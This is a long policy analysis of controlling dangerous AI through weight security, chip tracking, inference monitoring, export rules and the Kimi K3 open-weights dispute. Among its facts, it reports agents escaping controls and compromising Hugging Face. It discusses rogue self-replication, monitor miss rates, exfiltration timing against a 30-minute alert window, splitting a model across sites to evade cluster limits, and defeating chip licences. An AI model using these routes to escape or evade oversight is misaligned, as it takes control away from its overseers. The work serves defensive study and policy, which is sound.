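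Baker and colleagues do not claim to solve this problem. They limit their work to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. They also expect skilled cheats to be able to get around the chip-based checks until research has progressed substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but they work better when an operation needs many people. One or two people can run a server, and they may never be willing to report it.

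### Switching the chips off

As a last resort, Barnett proposes that states disconnect their AI chips from power and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This check is simple because inspectors can see that a machine is off without learning anything about its owner's models, and the owner can't fool them by disguising a workload.

It needs more political cooperation than any other measure because every participating government also gives up harmless inference, and the economic cost is a known difficulty. It also does nothing about chips that a government has hidden. Barnett expects some states to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, and to resist inspections of military data centres. Even a state that complied fully could find it hard to prove that it had no hidden chips.

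### What exists now, and against whom it works

Companies that sell access to models already use many controls on inference. Ansari lists 20 possible mechanisms. Six produce evidence about what a model is doing, seven help an outsider trust that evidence, and seven restrict the model or its user. Ansari rates how ready each one is, using research papers and the technical documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon as it stood on 22 May 2026, and chooses the more cautious rating where the sources leave doubt.

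| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology in use | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, filtering answers, limiting how much each customer can use |
| About two to three years away | 2 | Hardware proof of which model produced an answer |
| About five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof of the same thing, without revealing the weights |
| Speculative | 1 | Using the energy each request consumes as evidence for regulators |

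The 15 are less impressive than they look, because the top rating requires only that a major provider use the underlying technology, whether or not that technology would satisfy a regulator. For example, cloud companies can record which region handled a request, but the record shows where they sent it and does not prove which machine did the work.

Ansari therefore also rated how well each mechanism works against four kinds of opponent at three levels of capability. The opponents are the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, its users and people who fine-tune it. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against an unsophisticated user, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Three offer partial protection, and the other 17 are inadequate.

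A state can run a model on its own machines, where it doesn't have to keep honest records or apply anyone's filters. Hardware proof of which model ran, cryptographic signatures on the model's use of outside tools, and usage limits can still partly constrain it. However, a state might steal the signing keys or compromise the system that issues the proofs, and usage limits affect it only if it needs a commercial provider to reach a large scale.

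A second person checked Ansari's readiness ratings for seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 out of a possible 1 when near misses counted as less serious than wide ones, and a moderate 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven items are too few for a precise estimate, and Ansari warns against reading much into the figures. The check also covered readiness, not the second set of ratings, which produced the result about states. That result is still convincing because it follows from who controls the machines.

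The ratings don't cover consumer hardware or privately run open-weight models. Ansari mentions these only as cases where controls that depend on a provider become ineffective. The total of 15 therefore mainly describes what a cooperative company can do with a model on its own servers. Such measures are useful before a leak but do little against copies afterwards.

### How many machines would someone have to watch?

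Limiting inference is a much larger job for a government than limiting training. The government has to watch every machine able to run a dangerous model, rather than only the clusters large enough to train one, and there are far more such machines.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. The table shows how many copies of Kimi K3 these chips could run, assuming 16 B200s per copy, the minimum that vLLM's developers recommend for that chip type. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each copy takes about 40 H100-equivalents.

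| Chips, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Copies of K3 they could run |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | about 20 million | 500,000 |
| Five largest cloud and internet companies | about 14 million | 355,000 |
| All other owners | about 6 million | 145,000 |
| Smuggled into China (middle estimate) | 660,000 | 16,500 |

Knowing who owns the chips gives only a rough idea of where they are. Many of the chips in the third row are in large data centres that belong to AI developers, smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms, and would be fairly easy to find. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the rest, and there seems to be no reliable count of chips outside large sites. Even if inspectors found 99 per cent of the world's stock, the missing 1 per cent could run about 5,000 copies of K3.

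Smuggled chips are the hardest to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The paper combines two calculations. One takes the almost 300,000 diverted chips reported in indictments and the news and adds an allowance for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sells.

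Undetected cases are the main source of uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have noticed between 10 and 80 per cent of the diversion, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Not all the allegations have been proven. Later trade figures also suggest diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

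An investigator concerned with training would concentrate on the two large alleged schemes that account for most of the known cases, but the small cases also matter for inference. Epoch AI's list includes a Shenzhen merchant with 60 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, equivalent to only 19 H100s. Even the smaller version of the A100 has 40 GB of memory, so the 60 chips hold at least 2,400 GB, more than the 1,560 GB that K3 needs. K3 could therefore run on them, though slowly and spread across several old servers.

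Some chips fall outside American controls because other countries make them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A country relying on Huawei's chips would be at a severe disadvantage in training the best models, but it would have plenty of computing power to run copies of an existing one.

The number of machines is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a constant share escaped tracking, the amount that escaped would grow just as fast. Capacity for the long, repetitive inference that AI agents need grew 4.6 times in a year, so a count based on processing power understates this growth. Barnett suggests that governments limit sales to small buyers and offer them online access to large data centres instead. This would slow the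 spread of new chips but would not recover those already sold.

The claim that compute is a chokepoint therefore holds for large numbers of workers and fails for single copies.

Monitoring small machines too would burden people who have done nothing wrong. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and it is unsettled whether privacy laws would allow it. Baker and colleagues worry that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and want several parties to approve any enforcement action. A list of approved models could also stall legitimate work, such as Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, if it left out a model that people needed.

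### Why the monitors need the weights to stay put

Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring all use of a model requires knowing where all the copies are. They suggest keeping the weights in a data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. They present this as promising, and it may be the only practical approach, since the alternative is to monitor every capable machine in the world.

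Controls on inference are strongest while the weights are still secure, which partly weakens the claim that compute can serve as the chokepoint once weight security fails. After one copy gets out, inspectors with the same equipment can no longer tell how much inference is being run on the model, though they can still limit the total by supervising large clusters.

Monitoring is most likely to work while only the developer has the weights (situation 1). Inspectors would have only a few known sites to watch, and a cap on outgoing data would hinder theft and make the records easier to check. The highly secure inference centres that RAND describes would suit this kind of monitoring. The developer would still have to cooperate, and inspectors would have to consider that it might have kept a copy elsewhere.

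After a theft (situation 2), control over inference depends on who stole the model. A state could run it in its own data centres, where nearly all of Ansari's mechanisms fail. If a treaty required the state to declare its models, declaring this one would mean admitting the theft, so the state would have a strong reason to omit it. A criminal group would have fewer ways to run the model. It might rent chips, although customer checks by cloud companies are a known difficulty, or it might buy smuggled ones or break into someone else's servers. Police who found those machines could seize them, but could not be sure that the group had no other copy.

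Once the public has the weights (situation 3), governments could still require cloud companies to refuse to run a particular model. The companies could apply the provenance tests that compare a model's internals, since the files would be on their own servers, though customers might object to the inspection. Such a rule would make it difficult to offer the model openly to millions of people, but it would not affect private machines.

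A model running outside anyone's control (situation 4) might use computers whose owners had followed every rule. Each chip would be in its registered location, so location checks would find nothing wrong. Hardware that blocked unapproved models would stop it only on the machines that had such hardware. On the others, the owner would have to notice that a chip was doing unauthorized work.

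## What changes if the model copies itself?

The owner of a hijacked server can switch it off once somebody notices the intruder. If the intruder is a rogue model, switching off the server helps only if the model has not already copied itself to another machine.

### What a model would need to survive outside

To keep running without its developer, a model would need a copy of its weights outside the developer's systems, hardware to run them on, money or stolen access to get that hardware, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down.

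Getting the first copy out is hard if the developer limits outgoing data. Later copies are much easier, because the limit doesn't apply to a copy running elsewhere. A model might also not need to escape, because someone could download an open-weight model, or steal a closed one, and set it running with instructions to support itself.

A developer that notices an escape in progress may still be able to stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems, although Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) does not report that any weights left. OpenAI now uses an AI monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than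 a day before the break-in.

Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the network's speed. At one gigabit a second, a model could send out 225 gigabytes in that time, less than a quarter of a one-terabyte file. At ten gigabits a second, it could send the whole file in about 13 minutes. The monitor also has to raise the alarm. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks in all ten tests and missed 20 in all ten.

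A model that copied itself elsewhere would not necessarily need one large machine. Its layers can sit on different servers, with each server passing on only one list of numbers per token. If the list has 32,768 numbers of one byte each, a connection of one gigabyte a second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Delays between sites would slow each worker, though. If each token had to pass through ten sites and each step took 20 milliseconds, a worker would produce at most five tokens a second. But the sites could serve many workers at once, and a rule based only on the size of each cluster might miss all ten.

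### How large could a rogue population grow?

The best-known analysis of this question is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. They found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents. If such agents took 5 per cent of the market for email fraud in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to obtain payments, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could get chips through front companies or buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

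At more recent prices, $200 million would rent between 7,600 and 10,100 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. With two to eight workers per chip, these could run roughly 15,000 to 80,000 workers on a model the size of Kimi K3. Anthropic's 30,000 agents fall within that range, although Anthropic has far more chips for training and experiments.

METR thought competent AI agents could avoid a complete shutdown by spreading themselves over many small, hidden clusters. Investigators who found one cluster would learn little about the others if each had its own accounts, suppliers and security. Police have struggled to eliminate networks of human hackers for similar reasons, despite great effort.

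The main reply is that authorities can block payments for compute more easily than they can stop the crimes that raise the money. Email fraud has victims everywhere and needs almost no equipment, while running ten thousand chips takes buildings, electricity and one of the few sellers that can supply that many. A larger population of copies also leaves more payments and network traffic for investigators to notice. Governments could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's chips, and the agents' position would get worse as controls on new production improved.

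Small purchases are harder to stop, because some providers check their customers only lightly and one country with loose rules is enough to leave a gap. Agents could also pay people to buy equipment for them. So the reply is convincing about limiting scale but much weaker about eliminating every copy, for the same reason that controls on inference miss single copies.

A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that a running copy lasts *L* days on average before someone shuts it down, and that it takes *T* days to set up each new copy. Each copy then produces *L* / *T* others in its lifetime:

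- If copies last 5 days and need 10 days to set up another, each produces half a copy on average. A population of 100 falls to 50, then 25, and soon dies out.
- If copies last 20 days, each produces two, and 100 copies become 200, then 400, until money or hardware runs out.

Authorities therefore have to find copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find them all at once. Because larger populations are easier to detect, *L* would probably fall as the population grew, and the number of copies might settle where each one produced about one replacement. That would be a lasting problem, but a less serious one than exponential growth. Even if every running copy were gone, the process could start again from an inactive file on a forgotten disk.

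METR did not prioritize this threat model, although it considered some of the abilities involved important to test. There is a good case for that ranking. A model that survived on rented or stolen servers would still need further capabilities or many more resources to cause a catastrophe. Companies and governments would have far more chips than the rogue agents and could run equally good models on them. A model might also do more damage inside its developer's network, where it has legitimate access to powerful systems, than after escaping.

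These points are weaker if the rogue model is catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense. A few dozen workers that could design a pathogen would matter even if they used a negligible share of the world's chips.

### What tests of self-replication show

AISI tests the skills a model would need to copy itself with a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying a model onto that compute, and keeping access to the compute. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing time from a cloud company.

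Models have improved quickly at the tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

The tasks are simplified versions of what a model would face outside, and AISI thought the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A real escape requires every step in a sequence to work. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. Twenty independent attempts would raise its chance of at least one success to 94 per cent. But attempts aren't fully independent. A model that can't do one of the steps will fail every time, and each failure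 gives defenders another chance to notice.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate. These results are more than a year old, and newer models are considerably better at long computer tasks, so the 2025 scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

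### Why a cap on hardware weakens with time

If governments limited a rogue model to a small number of chips, the limit would hold back its growth at first. But a model that could do AI research might find ways to do more with the same chips.

A cluster at the treaty limit of 16 H100 chips would take about 500 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The table shows how long the same cluster would take to reach the same capability in later years, at three rates from the range that Barnett cites.

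| Yearly fall in computation | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 165 years | 55 years | 18 years |
| 10 times | 50 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| 60 times | 8 years | 50 days | 20 hours |

At the low rate, the cap still prevents the training run after three years. At the middle rate, it stops being useful during the third year. The highest rate would make it useless within two years, but progress that fast may not last that long.

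These rates describe the whole field, which has thousands of researchers and enormous clusters for experiments. A rogue model on 16 chips could run perhaps a few dozen workers, and would have to stop some of them to run experiments. It probably couldn't progress at close to these rates alone, but it wouldn't have to if other researchers kept publishing their methods, since it could read their papers.

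A larger rogue population might do much of the research itself, and its rate of progress would then depend on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time the population doubled its efficiency, the same chips would support twice as many workers. If the next doubling took exactly twice as much research, it would take the same amount of time as the last. If it took less research than that, progress would accelerate even under a fixed compute cap, and if it took more, progress would slow. Nobody knows which would happen, but a shortage of chips for experiments makes the slower outcomes more likely.

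If governments lowered the cap as methods improved, they would have to find smaller and smaller machines, so they might also restrict research on those methods. Barnett suggests tracking the relatively few people able to advance the field and interviewing them regularly. He points out that this would be far less effective once AI systems could do the work, because there would be no researcher to interview.

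A rogue model with strong hacking skills could also attack the controls themselves. Location checks depend on private keys and on servers that measure replies, and audits depend on the computers that store the records. A human thief might attack these too, but a model could try many of them at once. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, which a regulator could withdraw from a hijacked machine. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. Countries would also have to ensure that all the most advanced chips had it. Disconnecting the power is harder to defeat with software, but someone has to know where the machines are.

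### Would governments be ready?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND held from spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Current and former officials, RAND analysts and outside experts played the American president's senior national security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

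The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was a rogue model, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Doing both would be very difficult, so a wrong guess in the first few days could ruin the chance to respond correctly. Players in all four exercises wanted a private channel to China on rogue AI, set up before a crisis.

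They also found that the government had no detailed plan for identifying and shutting down compromised systems, and little ability to do so. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, some of them foreign. The players identified a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

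RAND wrote the agents' success into the scenario, so the exercises don't show how likely such a crisis is. They are better evidence about preparation, because many participants thought a response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as the scenario assumed.

### Last resorts

In the second round, players' ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examined electromagnetic pulse weapons and two other options. Vermeer assumed an AI that was spreading worldwide and threatened a catastrophe, and considered only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly by itself.

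Nuclear explosions high above the ground produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics below. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong field, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a building with metal walls and no windows cuts it about tenfold. Nobody can know without trying the attack how much computing equipment would fail. The attack could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer concluded that such an attack may not be a viable option.

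The United States could try to shut down the internet by disabling the systems that route traffic or translate website names into numerical addresses, or by physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling routing would require control of many foreign companies. Disabling the naming system might be easier, since American organisations run most of its central servers, but stored copies of its records would keep it working for a while, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables, and traffic could move to the connections that remained. Vermeer found that a shutdown would probably be incomplete and would severely disrupt society. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, because existing copies would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them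 without the internet.

**Specialised AI.** Vermeer considered two kinds of program that would spread through the same machines as the rogue model. One would use up computing power to leave less for the model, and the other would find and delete its copies. He rated this approach as more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative. The program that deleted copies would need enough independence to defeat a model that can adapt, which would make the program harder to control. A built-in off switch would help its makers control it, but the rogue model might find the switch and use it.

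The defenders' program would have a clear advantage in computing power, because it could use entire data centres while the rogue model would have to gather compute from scattered machines. Hardware controls could therefore help defeat the rogue model even if they failed to eliminate it, by keeping that advantage large.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre, because they lack global reach. He thought they would probably be better than a pulse whenever authorities could identify specific targets. Using them would require records of where the chips are, and agreements with their owners and with other governments about who may switch them off. He recommended making these arrangements before a crisis, and preventing the crisis if possible, since none of the three global options is likely to be reliable.

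## Should policy target weights, compute or both?

Vermeer's advice to prepare before a crisis does not specify which controls governments should build first. The United States has tried to control both weights and chips through export law. It dropped its control on weights before any company had to comply, but kept its controls on chips and extended them in November 2026.

### The American export control on weights

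The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods and technologies need an export licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to its list of controlled items for the first time, under the code ECCN 4E091.

The control covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Sending their weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse unless the destination was one of 18 allies. Companies based in the United States or those allied countries could store weights in most of the world without applying for one if they met security conditions. Foreign customers could still use the models online.

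BIS was so strict because it thought a single diversion could be disastrous and hard to contain. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and weights are easy to copy. BIS added that a hostile country with everything except the weights would still need thousands of advanced chips to train its own model, so the same rule limited exports of large numbers of chips. The rule also covered models trained abroad if their developers had used chips made with American technology, so even the control on weights partly depended on chips.

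BIS exempted weights that a developer had published. It knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Open models let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, for example, and small companies had used them to build leading translation tools. BIS also exempted published models that someone had trained further, up to a limit. The limit on further training was at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as much as Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's entire training took.

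Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were exempt too, because nobody would have reason to steal them. Open models trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026, so this exemption would have freed many closed models from the control within months of release.

ECCN 4E091 was designed for a case where only the developer had the weights (situation 1), and was meant to keep them from reaching a few hostile parties (situation 2). It left an obvious gap, because a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them. BIS responded that no published model was yet powerful enough to justify a control, and that the government would keep watching. This was reasonable in January 2025, but a government that waits for a dangerous open-weight model before acting will be too late to prevent that model's release.

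Because thieves do not apply for export licences, an export control on weights could reduce theft only indirectly, by keeping weights out of poorly protected foreign data centres.

### The controls that lasted

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes early objections to the chip controls from a technology trade group and from Nvidia, which said the rule covered hardware found in ordinary gaming computers. BIS seems to have dropped the weights control along with the rest of the rule, so its withdrawal is poor evidence about whether it would have worked.

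The withdrawal was also incomplete. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted in July 2026 that BIS had only issued a press release and told its staff not to enforce the rule. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations, and BIS could have started enforcing it again without notice. BIS deleted it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

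| Date | Weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No control | Licences for advanced chips going to China |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licences for the most advanced closed models | Worldwide licences, with exceptions and national quotas |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the control | BIS abandons the worldwide system but keeps earlier controls |
| January 2026 | A condition on some chip sales | Case-by-case review of some sales to China |
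| November 2026 | BIS deletes the control | Licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies |

BIS relaxed some chip controls in January 2026. It announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to National Law Review, cloud companies receiving the chips had to promise not to transfer weights trained on them, so a small control on weights remained as a condition of buying hardware.

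Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. The November rule limits this by requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre, or group of data centres working as one, that gives companies headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

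That limit hinders training much more than inference. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But 750 H200s could run 46 copies of Kimi K3, at 16 chips each. The rule also does not restrict a criminal group based outside the listed countries. It controls who can develop the next model and was never designed to stop people from running an existing one.

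It may already be having that effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times) says Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.AI's next large model, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, and the rule could delay it further. These claims come from unnamed people, and some are forecasts. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026), so the full effect will take time to appear.

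Because both companies publish their weights, slowing their training would also delay public access to the next capability. Compute controls can therefore indirectly control weights that do not exist yet. They do nothing about K3 or K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download. Better methods could also offset the loss of chips. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion weights, matches models three or four times its size.

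### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model soon topped a major coding leaderboard. Within days, Axios reported that the Trump administration might ban advanced Chinese models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Parts of the administration had apparently already tried to introduce something close to a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that officials also considered sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation.

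Microsoft led the industry's response, the open letter of 24 July against prohibiting open weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among its signatories by early August. The letter argues that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed, since outsiders can break into them and cannot see how they fail. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and concentrates power, while open weights let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. It also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique.

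The letter's point about break-ins assumes situation 2, in which a thief gets the weights of a closed model. The risk of theft is a good reason to improve security but a weak reason to publish, because publishing gives the thief the same weights without a break-in. The argument about concentrated power is a stronger reason to publish.

In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban. Of the two dangers he described, the one that worries him more is that an authoritarian government builds a more powerful model than any American company has and uses it for military dominance or repression. Such a government might train the model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so it would make no difference whether anyone published the weights or whether American businesses used them. This is situation 1, in which the developer itself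 is the dangerous party.

His second worry is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or biological attack, or that the model itself will have dangerous goals. He accepts that open weights may carry more risk here, since nobody can withdraw them and safeguards are hard to enforce. But he argues that banning American companies from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

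This objection is convincing for situation 3. A ban on use would affect only people who obey the law, and the file would remain available to everyone else. The objection would not have applied to stopping Moonshot from publishing K3, but only China could have done that.

Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models before release. Chip controls address his first worry directly, but they address the second only by slowing the training of models outside American law. Distillation matters because it partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

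Only the testing directly addresses dangerous open models. A test before release can keep a model in situation 1, where its developer can still protect it. This works only if somebody can stop a developer from publishing a model that fails, so mandatory testing would amount to restricting the weights of the worst models. Amodei says testing would also have to be global, including China, which he thinks may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Some dangerous models might still pass, because tests can miss abilities that appear only after fine-tuning or with much more inference.

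Both sides had commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from a ban on cheap rivals, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety as a cover. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips people need to run open models themselves. These interests are a reason to judge the arguments on their merits.

### What the government did next

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the administration had not banned these models by mid-October. It also had not put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, because of distillation. It had restricted government purchases and, in September, issued a public warning about distillation.

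On 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services that use its models. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the department feared officials and contractors would send sensitive data to China. That concern is sensible for government computers, but it is unrelated to what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy of a model.

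The State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over trade secrets the same day. One was an AI company founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets. A court had partly overturned his conviction in August. The sanctions were about methods leaking through an employee, which securing weights alone would not prevent.

With the November chip rule, the government had acted on the first two of Amodei's requests, though it was still willing to consider H200 sales to China. None of these measures required anyone to test a model before publishing its weights.

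### China's proposal to license weights

China, the main supplier of leading open-weight models, has meanwhile proposed a control on weights of its own. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines a draft that the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 16 October 2026. It would require an export licence for the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any of these thresholds:

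- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or how much people use it.

The first threshold is the one BIS had used. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached it, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The second threshold would cover four models, including K3. A developer could avoid it by making a smaller model, although the top-ten test might then apply. The ministry has not said whose rankings it would use.

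It is unclear whether publishing weights would count as exporting them under the Chinese draft. A registration form issued with the draft includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. If so, the Chinese control would cover the publication of weights, which ECCN 4E091 exempted, and would bind companies that an American ban could not reach. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that foreigners could still use the models online. China would then have the same arrangement as BIS in 2025, with customers able to use the models while the weights stay in the country.

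The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it cannot affect existing releases and gives companies a reason to publish large models before it becomes law. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in early November, during the consultation, but the timing does not show that the draft hurried the release. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants the controls on large models mainly to protect intellectual property. If so, any slowing of the public spread of dangerous capabilities would be a side effect, and Beijing could drop the controls whenever open releases became more useful to it.

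### Three strategies

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue for securing both in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Comparing advanced AI to nuclear technology, they propose that governments track AI chips much as they track the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and that companies protect their weights and build safeguards into their models. These measures are mainly meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Against rival states, the three rely on deterrence. If one country seemed close to an overwhelming advantage in AI, others could threaten to sabotage its project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, attacks on its data centres.

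The strategy fits situation 1 and the early part of situation 2. Weight security keeps criminals from getting the weights, and chip tracking limits what they can do with them if that security fails. Each measure covers some of the other's failures, which is the best argument for having both.

The weak part of the argument is its comparison of AI chips to nuclear material. A government can keep track of bomb material because few people have a legitimate use for it and a bomb needs a certain minimum amount. Most AI chips are used for ordinary business, and a single server can run K3, so tracking chips would probably miss small operations. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that nuclear controls also fail sometimes but are still worthwhile because they make a weapon much harder to get. That is fair, but unlike stolen uranium, a leaked model can be copied.

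Deterrence may also conflict with security. A state can only threaten a project it can observe, so protection good enough to keep out every foreign spy might make rival states more fearful and more likely to act on a wrong guess. Aiming for security that stops criminals, at about SL3 or SL4, would reduce the conflict but leave the weights exposed to the most capable states.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restricting open weights is misdirected and that oversight should focus on compute. This is persuasive for situation 3. Once anyone can download a model, a restriction mostly affects people who would have used it responsibly, and a country that forbids its own companies to publish models cannot stop foreign companies from doing so. Large-scale use still takes many chips, and if the best results come to require heavy inference, as Ord expects, oversight of compute will catch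 more of that use.

But Gomes's argument is much less convincing for an unpublished model. Before release, a single decision not to publish can keep the weights from everyone except anyone who steals them. After release, governments would have to watch individual servers. A policy that gave up control of release would therefore miss the easiest stage at which to control a model that could help a few people make a pathogen.

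Restricting a model's weights may delay access to its capabilities by only a few months, because someone else may soon publish an equally good model. Controls on training hardware can reduce the number of developers able to do that, so the two approaches can complement each other.

Barnett concludes that both approaches are poor substitutes for not training the dangerous model. He finds that the options get worse from each of the four situations to the next, and that even in situation 1 governments could not be sure of containing the model. A ban on training is easier to enforce, because large training runs are much easier to find than inference.

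Nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training, so a training ban cautious enough to prevent dangerous models would also prevent many harmless and useful ones. Every country able to train such models would have to accept the limit, and later accept lower ones. Barnett replies that controls imposed after a dangerous model exists would need just as much international cooperation and would require monitoring far more machines. He is right, but that does not make a ban likely, and governments that fail to agree on one may still have to deal with a dangerous model.

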